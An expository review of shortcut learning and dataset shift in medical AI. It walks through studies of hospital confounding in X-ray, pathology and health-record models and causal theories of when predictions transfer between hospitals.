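Pneumonia was about 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other two sites. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

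The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, which allowed five comparisons between internal and external results:

| Trained on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five losses were statistically significant. Two were between NIH and Mount Sinai, one in each direction, and the third was the joint model's loss in Indiana. The remaining two losses may also be real, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and a test with so few cases could easily miss a loss of several hundredths.

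In the table, the joint model scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, far higher than the models trained at a single hospital. But when the researchers tested it on each hospital's images separately, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained there alone.

### Why pooling rewards recognising the hospital

Part of the explanation is that a network can easily tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained one solely to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the test images from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

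At the start of joint training, a model can't yet detect anything in the lungs. If it can't recognise the hospital either, the best it can do is give every patient the average risk. Recognising the hospital lets it give Mount Sinai's patients a risk of 34% and NIH's patients a risk of 1%, which makes its average error much smaller, so standard training favours this shortcut. A model trained only at Mount Sinai can't reduce its error this way, because all its images come from there.

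A causal graph of the pooled data has arrows from the hospital to both variables:

marks on the image ← hospital → pneumonia label

The marks and pneumonia have no effect on each other, but they are associated because they share a cause.

The AUROC then rewards the shortcut a second time, when the researchers test the model on both hospitals together, because many of the pairs of patients it compares come from different hospitals. From the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, one can work out roughly where the two patients in each pair come from:

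| Patient with pneumonia | Patient without | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73% | All |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | Half, by chance |
| NIH | NIH | 7% | Half, by chance |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | None |

A rule that ranks patients only by hospital, without using the X-ray, should therefore have an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861. A model that ranks patients first by hospital, and then within each hospital as well as the joint model did, would have an AUROC of 0.93. This is almost exactly the joint model's result, so the joint model's whole advantage could have come from telling the hospitals apart.

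However, some of the ranking between hospitals may have been legitimate. The model trained only at Mount Sinai also did well on the joint test set, with an AUROC of 0.862, although its training had not rewarded it for distinguishing the two hospitals. Mount Sinai's inpatients were probably sicker, and their X-rays may really have looked worse.

### Changing only the prevalence

Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by drawing five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and training a new model on each group. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The fourth column below gives a calculation of how well the hospital alone would predict pneumonia.

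| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC from hospital alone | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as in the internal test. The more the rates differed, in either direction, the better the model did in the internal test. The scanners and labelling methods stayed the same, so they can't explain the improvement. This is much stronger evidence than the original drop in performance in Indiana, which could have come from the different patients or stricter labels there.

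The evidence that the shortcut made the models worse in Indiana is weaker. All four models trained on unequal rates scored lower there than the balanced one, but with only 39 cases the confidence intervals overlap widely. The published significance tests compare each model's internal and external results, but don't compare the models with one another in Indiana. In the original data, the joint model had a higher AUROC in Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital model (0.725 and 0.756), perhaps because it trained on more images. A large gap between internal and external results can mean that the shortcut inflated the internal result without making the model worse elsewhere.

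Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network sorted 6,254 of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers examined the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

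Covering up the obvious clues would not have been enough either. Technicians place a metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and these markers differed between hospitals. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

### Hip fractures with the circumstances balanced

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested the same model on different sets of patients. They trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays, 3% of them from patients with a fracture. The fracture model had an AUROC of 0.78. Other networks used the same images to predict the model of scanner (AUROC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79).

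Such details help predict fractures because staff treat a suspected fracture differently from routine hip pain. A model that used only hospital process data, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this score.

To find out what information the fracture model was using, the researchers built several test sets, each with 207 X-rays from patients with fractures and about as many from patients without. From one set to the next, they chose patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures in more respects.

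| Patients without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other process data | 0.52 |

Matching doesn't change whether an X-ray shows a fracture, so a model that detected fractures should have kept most of its accuracy. This model's score fell to 0.52 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is about chance. The matched comparison may be somewhat harder, because patients without fractures whose doctors ordered urgent X-rays probably have hips that are more abnormal than most. But that seems unlikely to reduce a working fracture detector to chance.

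Badgeley and colleagues then repeated the test on a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients. This test was less strict because there were fewer variables to match on. Still, the result suggests that a network can learn to detect fractures from X-rays collected in ordinary care without depending on the circumstances in which they were taken.

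A shortcut like this can cause trouble even at the source hospital. If the model predicts a high risk because the image has signs of an urgent order, and the doctor raises her own estimate because she knows the order was urgent, she counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the model's prediction with her own information as if the two were independent. The AUROC was only slightly lower than for a model trained on all the data together (0.90 compared with 0.91). But the AUROC is a poor test of double counting, which mainly harms calibration by making the estimated risks too extreme.

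### Editing the image

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained models on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset in the same way. Its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A model that can tell the two collections apart can therefore perfectly separate the patients with COVID-19 from those without it, using any systematic difference between the collections, including arrows drawn on published figures.

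The models did very well on held-back images from this dataset, but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where positive and negative images came from the same region.

The researchers considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler models might have been less prone to shortcuts, but they lost just as much. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so they could include infected patients with normal X-rays. The loss remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

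The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one from a negative image lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients' positions differed between the collections.

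External validation can't provide this kind of evidence. A model might fail at another hospital because of a shortcut or because of differences in the labels or patients, and it may succeed by using a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered the chest from the front or the back, equally well in both datasets. If both hospitals X-ray sicker patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front, a model that relies on the beam's direction could pass an external test without detecting disease.

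DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but their measurements do not fully support this. Half of the performance did not transfer. Some of the rest could have come from shortcuts that do transfer, but DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much.

Ink on the skin can have a similar effect. Winkler and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a network that distinguishes moles from melanomas. According to *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, the network rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when they had markings next to them, and its specificity (the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared) fell significantly. Doctors tend to mark the lesions that worry them, so ink would help predict melanoma in many collections of photographs.

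Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tests whether they can separate positive from negative X-rays. They could in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This suggests that careful curation may reduce such shortcuts, although a network that responds only to sharpness would not detect a left-right marker. Gathering more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

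### Shuffling the pixels

Editing works only for shortcuts that someone has thought of. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, tried to measure shortcuts without naming them. They randomly rearranged all the pixels of each X-ray, which destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of light and dark. No radiologist could diagnose anything from the result. If a model trained on shuffled images still beats chance, they take its success as a measure of the shortcuts in the data, and subtract it:

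estimated external AUROC = source AUROC − (shuffled AUROC − 0.5)

For MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.85 and the shuffled one 0.63. The formula predicts about 0.72 elsewhere (the published figure is 0.73, presumably calculated from unrounded values). On X-rays from Stanford, the model reached 0.73.

They repeated this with CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and clinical notes, shuffling the words and letters of the notes. On average, the source AUROC was 0.20 higher than the external AUROC, while the estimate was 0.04 lower. The estimate was closer to the external AUROC than the source AUROC was in 8 of 11 comparisons. It did worse for the Stanford model, whose AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 at two other sites when the formula predicted a fall of 0.07.

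The formula makes a strong assumption by subtracting all of the shuffled model's success. A model that can also use shapes may rely much less on the mix of light and dark than a model that has nothing else. On the heart tracings, the shuffled model scored 0.88, almost as high as the ordinary model's 0.90, so the formula predicted that the ordinary model would score 0.52 at the new site, which is nearly chance. It actually scored 0.70, so it must have learned something from the shape of the tracing that was also true there.

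The mix of light and dark can also reflect disease, since fluid makes the lungs look whiter on an X-ray. Shuffling destroys shortcuts that have a shape, such as the left-right markers. The two errors work in opposite directions, which may partly explain why the average comes out so well. The method is useful as a warning when no external data are available, but it can't replace an external test.

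### Hospital signatures in pretrained pathology models

Most of these experiments used networks trained for one diagnosis. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of images that usually aren't labelled with diagnoses. In pathology, the images are small patches of stained tissue. The model turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and developers train a simple classifier on these embeddings.

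According to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026), the models should be less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners because their training images come from many laboratories. But the paper also cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

Differences between laboratories can be obvious in the images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches from one Dutch hospital that are clearly more purple than patches of the same tissue type from another.

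*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A simple classifier trained on the models' embeddings identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the type of cancer with 69% to 83% accuracy.

Each slide supplied ten patches, and the paper does not mention keeping them together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The classifier might therefore have recognised individual slides to some extent, which would make both tasks look easier than they are.

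The researchers also measured what makes two patches similar in the eyes of a model. For each patch they found the 50 others with the closest embeddings, and defined a robustness index:

robustness index = neighbours with the same type of cancer ÷ neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. Only the model Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older model it was meant to improve on.

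To see whether this affected diagnosis, they used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. They examined its mistakes on breast and colon cancer, for which they had images from all five centres. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of the neighbours that showed the wrong cancer would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. These neighbours can't come from the same slide as the patch because they show a different cancer, so the possible flaw in how the data were divided doesn't affect this result.

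The same group and researchers in Berlin later developed PathoROB, a public benchmark with image patches from 34 medical centres. The hospital could be identified from the embeddings of 20 foundation models with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

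PathoROB uses a revised index with a maximum of 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that models' scores on this index range from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Further training can also weaken the hospital signature. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised every model's index by 0.048 to 0.366 and brought the scores close to 0.9.

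### Detecting the hospital and using it

Even if a classifier can accurately identify the hospital from a model's embeddings, the model's diagnoses may not depend on the hospital. De Jong and colleagues' classifier identified the hospital with 96% accuracy from Virchow2's embeddings and 93% from those of the older Virchow. Yet Virchow2 had the better robustness index (1.2 compared with 0.93), which means that the hospital had less influence on which patches counted as similar.

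Whether a classifier uses the hospital's signature also depends on its training data. When Zech and colleagues gave the hospitals in the pneumonia study equal rates of pneumonia, the model performed equally well at the hospitals it was trained on and at outside hospitals. The training hospitals were presumably just as recognisable as before, but recognising them no longer helped to predict the label, so training would not have favoured it.

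De Jong and colleagues are more concerned. They argue that because hospitals treat different patients, the hospital's signature probably overlaps with real biology in the embeddings, so developers may be unable to remove one without damaging the other. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* that forcing a model to ignore all differences between sites may also suppress differences that matter for diagnosis.

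De Jong and colleagues also tested whether a classifier that can weight some numbers in an embedding more than others would avoid the problem. This classifier was also wrong more often on the patches that the neighbour method got wrong because of the centre. Both methods may have used information about the hospital, but some patches are hard to classify by any method. Changing the stain or scanner while keeping the tissue the same would separate the two explanations.

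## Health records as records of clinicians' decisions

A hospital's habits are much easier to find in the tables of a health record than in X-rays, where a network has to infer them from markers and shades of grey. The record has a lactate result because a doctor ordered the test, a drug because she prescribed it, and a hospital stay because she thought the patient too ill to go home. Each entry depends on the patient's illness, but also on what the clinician suspected and on the hospital's usual practice.

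Clinicians' decisions affect the data through measurement, treatment, selection and definition. Researchers have measured some of these effects in real records, but other examples, including the most famous one, are partly reconstructions or thought experiments.

### Tests as a sign of worry

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared two ways of predicting whether a patient would be alive three years later. One used the result of a laboratory test. The other used only the timing of the order, which included the time of day, the day of the week and how often doctors repeated it. For 233 of 272 common tests at two Boston hospitals (86%), the presence of an order was associated with survival, regardless of the result. When they directly compared timing and results for 174 tests, timing predicted survival better for 118 (68%).

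Hospital routine explains much of the timing of blood tests. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready when the team visits patients three or four hours later. A doctor who orders a test at another hour is probably worried about the patient. The review also describes how researchers noticed a 24-hour rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients and attributed it to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

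Some of the signal may reflect whether a patient is an inpatient or an outpatient. Agniel and colleagues cite a finding that patients with kidney failure are more likely than healthier patients to have their creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am. Outpatient clinics are mostly closed then, so a night-time test partly indicates that the patient is in hospital.

These measurements from real records don't show that a model using test orders will fail elsewhere, because an order is just as informative at another hospital if the doctors there order the test for the same reasons. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) therefore treats ordering as a separate mechanism, P(test order | demographics, disease status), which can change while the disease stays the same.

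Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Doctors have traditionally measured it when they feared shock, not as a daily routine. *An Analysis of Lactate Measurement Patterns in Critical Care* (2025) cites a study in which the rate of measurement rose from 11% in 2003 to 48% in 2013. The table applies these two rates to a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die whichever rate applies.

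| | Lactate measured in 11% | Lactate measured in 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients with a measurement | 55 of 110 (50%) | 85 of 480 (18%) |
| Deaths among the rest | 45 of 890 (5%) | 15 of 520 (3%) |

A model trained on the first column would give every patient with a lactate measurement a risk of 50%. Under the later habit, their real risk is 18%, although nobody's health has changed.

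Suchi Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University has described a real model that may have failed in this way. The model, trained on data from 2011 to 2013, predicted an adverse event from laboratory tests. It did very well on data from 2014 but much worse on data from 2015, which the group attributes to a change in doctors' ordering patterns. Without figures for the drop, or a test that rules out other changes in 2015, the account is only anecdotal evidence for a plausible cause. It still illustrates that one good year is weak evidence that a model will keep working. The model itself may also change ordering patterns, if doctors begin to order tests in response to its alerts.

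Developers can't hide which patients had which tests just by filling in the missing results. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a separate model estimated the missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before the main model made its predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the main model still had partial access to information about who had been tested for what.

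### Asthma and pneumonia

The famous example concerns treatment. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues developed models to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997). They hoped doctors could then treat high-risk patients in hospital and send low-risk patients home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model whose terms a doctor can inspect, and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death (*Intelligible models for HealthCare*, 2015).

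*Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) describes a model that correctly learned that pneumonia patients with asthma tended to survive, although asthma does not protect against pneumonia. According to the paper, Caruana's team traced the pattern to a policy of admitting these patients directly to intensive care, where they received more aggressive treatment. They survived because of that treatment, but the model could not identify it as the cause.

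At a hospital without this policy, the model's predictions for asthma patients would be far too low. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die at the source hospital, compared with 11% of the others, and that 15% of those with asthma would die on an ordinary ward. The target hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma, and treats them all on ordinary wards. The model predicts 5 deaths among the asthma patients, and 15 occur. Across all 1,000 patients it predicts 104 deaths and 114 occur, so a hospital that checked only the total might miss the error. The model would also rank the asthma patients as the safest when they are in the most danger, so they would be sent home first.

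The model would be dangerous even at the source hospital if doctors used it to decide whom to send home. The training data could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the doctors wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Lasko and colleagues see this mismatch as the real error. Cooper's team had stated that they assumed the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but the assumption fails for asthma patients. External validation might not reveal the problem, because predicted deaths would match actual deaths at another hospital with the same intensive care policy.

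Caruana's team repaired the model by hand, changing the weights for asthma and other terms that seemed counterintuitive. Lasko and colleagues object that this treats a symptom and leaves the model predicting the wrong thing. Their objection is reasonable, because the repair depends on someone noticing the odd term. Few doctors would be suspicious if good treatment had only made a serious risk factor look moderate. The records also don't contain the correct weight, because the hospital did not send such patients home and see what happened.

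Training only on untreated patients would not solve this either, as Schulam and Saria point out, because patients whom doctors choose not to treat differ from the rest. They propose models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment, or under none. They demonstrated the problem by simulating patients under two treatment policies and training the same standard model on each set of data. The two versions' risk scores for the same test patients differed by an average of 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their AUROCs were similar (0.853 and 0.832), so someone who checked only how well the models ranked patients could easily have missed the policy's influence.

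In the pneumonia case, researchers measured the association between asthma and survival but inferred the explanation afterwards. The explanation is convincing, although people with asthma might also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. The harm to patients is hypothetical, as the accounts describe what could have happened if doctors had relied on the model.

### Who gets into the data

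Developers often exclude patients with sparse records from a model's training data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined how the amount of recorded data varied with health in 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. They used the anaesthetists' rating of each patient's health, in which class 1 is a healthy person and class 4 is someone with a life-threatening disease. Class 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as class 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. A developer who requires, say, five days of laboratory results will therefore unintentionally select for sicker patients, keeping most of the very sick and excluding most of the healthy.

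Errors in selecting patients can also distort a study's results even when most patients are selected correctly. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compares a reliable reference list for a pneumonia study with the results of a simple search of the records. The search came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases changed the mortality rate substantially. A narrower search improved the result, though the researchers warn that it might have introduced other biases that would be hard to estimate.

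Hospitals select patients too, through their admission policies. Butler and colleagues discuss a hypothetical model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital, with admission as a collider between asthma and heart failure. They argue that someone without asthma must have had worse heart failure to be admitted, so a model trained on admitted patients treats asthma as protective. This resembles the pneumonia case, except that the apparent protection comes from who was admitted rather than from treatment.

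They don't provide numbers, so the table uses invented ones for 2,000 people with heart failure, 20% of whom also have severe asthma. Heart failure is severe in a quarter of those with severe asthma and a quarter of those without. After a hospital stay, 40% of patients with severe heart failure and 10% of those with mild heart failure are readmitted. Both hospitals admit everyone with severe heart failure or severe asthma. Of the remaining patients, the strict hospital admits 10% and the lenient one 50%.

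| | Everyone | Strict hospital | Lenient hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, severe heart failure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Asthma, mild heart failure | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| No asthma, severe heart failure | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| No asthma, mild heart failure | 1,200 | 120 | 600 |
| Readmission rate with asthma | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Readmission rate without asthma | 17.5% | 33% | 22% |

A model trained at the strict hospital with asthma as an input, but not the severity of the heart failure, will predict a readmission rate of 33% for the lenient hospital's patients without asthma. The real rate is 22%, so the model would predict about 110 too many readmissions per 1,000 such patients. Among patients with equally severe heart failure, asthma makes no difference to readmission. It helps the model only as a substitute for severity, so the error disappears if the records include severity.

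Butler and colleagues recommend a weighting that would count each of the strict hospital's 120 patients with mild heart failure and no asthma ten times, because the hospital admitted one in ten such patients. This restores the original 1,200 and lowers the predicted return rate to 17.5%. Butler and colleagues expect the resulting model to stay valid when the admission policy changes. In this example, its prediction is somewhat too low for the lenient hospital, which also selects its patients and where 22% of those without asthma return. To get 22%, a developer would have to count each of the 120 patients five times, which requires knowing the admission rates at both hospitals. If the inputs omit severity, a model that is right for the general population can still be wrong for hospitalized patients.

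### What counts as sepsis

The outcome a model predicts can depend on clinicians' decisions as much as its inputs do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if she has a suspected infection and her organ function has worsened by at least two points on a standard score. Databases rarely include a doctor's suspicion, so researchers infer it when a doctor ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics within a certain time of each other. Researchers must choose that time window and decide whether sepsis begins with the suspicion or with the decline in organ function.

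Suppose a patient's score worsens at 10 am, and her doctor orders a culture at 2 pm and antibiotics an hour later. The definition can be read as placing onset at either the worsening score or the culture order, so an alert at noon could count as two hours late or two hours early.

In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance within and across methods*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) found that small variations in coding the same official definition markedly changed how well a method performed and also affected comparisons between methods. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the definition also mattered for a sepsis model trained on local data. Its ability to rank patients, the share of its alerts that were right and the amount of warning it gave all varied considerably with the definition. These effects were measured without moving a model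 to another hospital. Two hospitals that both report using Sepsis-3 may therefore get different results from the same model partly because their analysts coded the definition differently.

A label can change when clinical habits change, even if the code that computes it stays the same. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) trained replicas of two commercial sepsis models on MIMIC patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later years up to 2019. One replica used the inputs that Epic had published, and the other used Dascena's. Towards the end of that period, intensive care staff changed how they took samples for microbiology, which delayed the recorded onset of sepsis. A later recorded onset can make a model's alerts look earlier, even though staff get no more time to act.

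In the same study, a change in diagnosis codes had a much larger effect. The models with Epic's inputs lost between 0.08 and 0.20 of AUROC over the years, while those with Dascena's lost only 0.02 to 0.05. In 2015 American hospitals had switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next edition of the international diagnosis codes. The models with Epic's inputs used these codes, so the switch replaced the codes they had learned from with unfamiliar ones. When the researchers retrained these models without diagnosis codes, the loss shrank by 0.15. The commercial products might have performed differently, since the researchers had only the lists of inputs and did not allow for any retraining by hospitals.

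New diseases cause a similar problem. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no ICD-10 code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

### Which causes a developer can control

Lasko and colleagues divide the causes of failure at new sites into experimental ones, which developers can reduce by working more carefully, and inherent ones, which arise from how hospitals generate their data.

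| Cause of failure | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Experimental | A pattern that occurs in the training patients by chance |
| Information leak | Experimental | An input that becomes available only after the diagnosis |
| Different variable definitions | Experimental | Sepsis by billing code or by clinical criteria |
| Wrong question | Experimental | Survival in hospital used to predict survival at home |
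| Different prevalence of a disease's causes | Inherent | Diet, genetics or exposure to a drug |
| Site-specific processes | Inherent | When doctors order a test |

Developers can easily leak information about the outcome into a model's inputs by accident. A developer might use sepsis patients' records from admission to the onset of sepsis, and other patients' records from admission to discharge. Patients usually come off a ventilator near the end of a stay, so this event would appear mostly in the second group, and the model would learn to predict that patients who have come off a ventilator won't get sepsis. A doctor could not use this pattern, because when making a prediction she doesn't know whether her patient's record will end in sepsis or discharge.

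Correcting such errors may not be enough. The developers of CheXNet, a model for chest X-rays, at first split their data by image, so pictures of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. Lasko and colleagues report that the model still failed to transfer to other sites after the developers fixed this.

The two types overlap more than the table shows. When doctors use the pneumonia model to decide which patients to send home, it predicts the wrong thing for that decision, which is the developers' or users' mistake. When the model is used only to predict deaths at a hospital with a different intensive care policy, the same asthma term fails for an inherent reason. Sepsis labels also belong to both types, because a developer can standardise the code but can't standardise when doctors send off a culture.

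Lasko and colleagues argue that many failures have inherent causes, but they know of no experiment that has measured how much each type of cause contributes. The ICD switch is a reason for caution about their view, because it accounted for most of the worst losses in the replicated Epic models and was only a change of identifiers, which their table classes as controllable. That result comes from one hospital over time, however, so the same proportions can't be assumed when a model moves between hospitals.

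One response to inherent causes is to remove the inputs that depend on local habits, and formal rules exist for deciding which ones to exclude. Lasko and colleagues consider hardly any recorded variable stable, so they expect that removing all such inputs could leave the model with very little information. They add that human experts use this information too. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and this is considered legitimate. The comparison is fair as long as she knows the local habits. A radiologist who moved to a new hospital would soon learn that the emergency doctors there order X-rays for everyone, whereas a fixed model would continue to treat each order as it did at the source hospital.

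They propose splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would make predictions from that condition. The retinal scanner example used a similar split, and the developers retrained only the part that mapped the tissue.

With ordinary records, the underlying condition is much harder to define. Lasko and a colleague used statistical independence to extract 2,000 hidden variables from a large set of records, then used them to predict liver transplants ten years ahead. The strongest predictors matched the leading causes of liver cancer in the correct order. This suggests that the variables correspond to real diseases, but it does not test whether the disease model would work at a second hospital, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation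 of their plan. They also ask why a hospital that has to retrain half the model should not retrain all of it. They answer that a separate disease model would be medical knowledge that hospitals could share, and that the process models would show how care differs between hospitals. These benefits would not necessarily make the predictions more accurate.

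## What theory guarantees, and under which assumptions

Lasko and colleagues want hospitals to share a disease model while each trains its own process model. This can work only if the disease part stays the same when local habits change. Causal theories of prediction start from a general version of this idea, the assumption of independent mechanisms, which says that the mechanisms behind the data neither influence nor carry information about one another. According to *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a change of environment then affects only some of them.

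Suppose sepsis causes a sign such as rapid breathing. Sepsis affects 10% of patients, and the sign appears in 70% of them and in 20% of everyone else. One can write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(sepsis) × P(sign | sepsis) = P(sign) × P(sepsis | sign)

Both sides are correct, but only the left side follows the causal arrow. If the share of patients with sepsis doubles to 20%, only one term changes on the left, but both change on the right. The share of patients with the sign rises from 25% to 30%, and the share of those patients who have sepsis rises from 28% to 47%. A developer who knows the direction of the arrow knows which quantities are likely to stay the same when conditions at the hospital change.

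Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, defend the assumption by arguing that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not change when its inputs do. This is convincing for the effect of an infection on breathing, but less so for how staff behave. Doctors who see more sepsis may also start to order tests on weaker suspicion, in which case sepsis prevalence and test ordering change together.

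### The stability rule

In 2011 Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams, which are causal graphs with shift variables. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) uses them to decide when researchers may apply an experiment's result to a population they can only observe.

For prediction, the same diagrams give a simple rule. P(Y|Z), the risk given a set of inputs Z, is the same at every hospital if Z separates Y from the shift variable. To check this, one follows every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Z separates them if it blocks every path, and it can block a path in two ways:

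- Z includes a variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path contains a collider, and Z includes neither the collider nor any of its effects.

| Path | Do the inputs block it? |
|---|---|
| hospital → age → sepsis | Yes, if they include age |
| hospital → test order ← sepsis | Yes, if they include neither the order nor the test result |
| hospital → sepsis | Never |

Sometimes the remedy is to add an input. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) applies the rule to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. If the model's inputs also included whether the patient went to intensive care, its predictions would remain valid under a different admission policy. This would not have helped doctors use the model for triage, because they had to decide before that information was available.

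An unstable relationship can still be useful. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) calls a causal effect transportable if researchers can calculate its value in the new population from experiments in the old one and observations in both. The same idea applies to predictions. In the label shift example, P(Y|X) differs between the clinic and the referral hospital, but the hospital can correct the clinic's risk estimates if it knows its own prevalence.

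### Causes and symptoms

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) distinguished between predicting an outcome from its causes and predicting it from its effects, such as symptoms. As *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) explains, the direction determines what a developer can learn from patients whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose 25% of patients at the source hospital have a finding, and 28% of those patients have the disease. The target hospital reports only that 30% of its patients have the finding.

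If the finding is a cause of the disease, the report contains no information about the risk for patients with the finding, because P(X) and P(Y|X) are separate mechanisms. The developer should keep the prediction of 28%. If the finding is a symptom, and the disease still produces it as often as before, the disease must be more common at the target hospital. With the figures for rapid breathing, the prevalence of the disease must be 20%, and the developer should raise the prediction to 47%.

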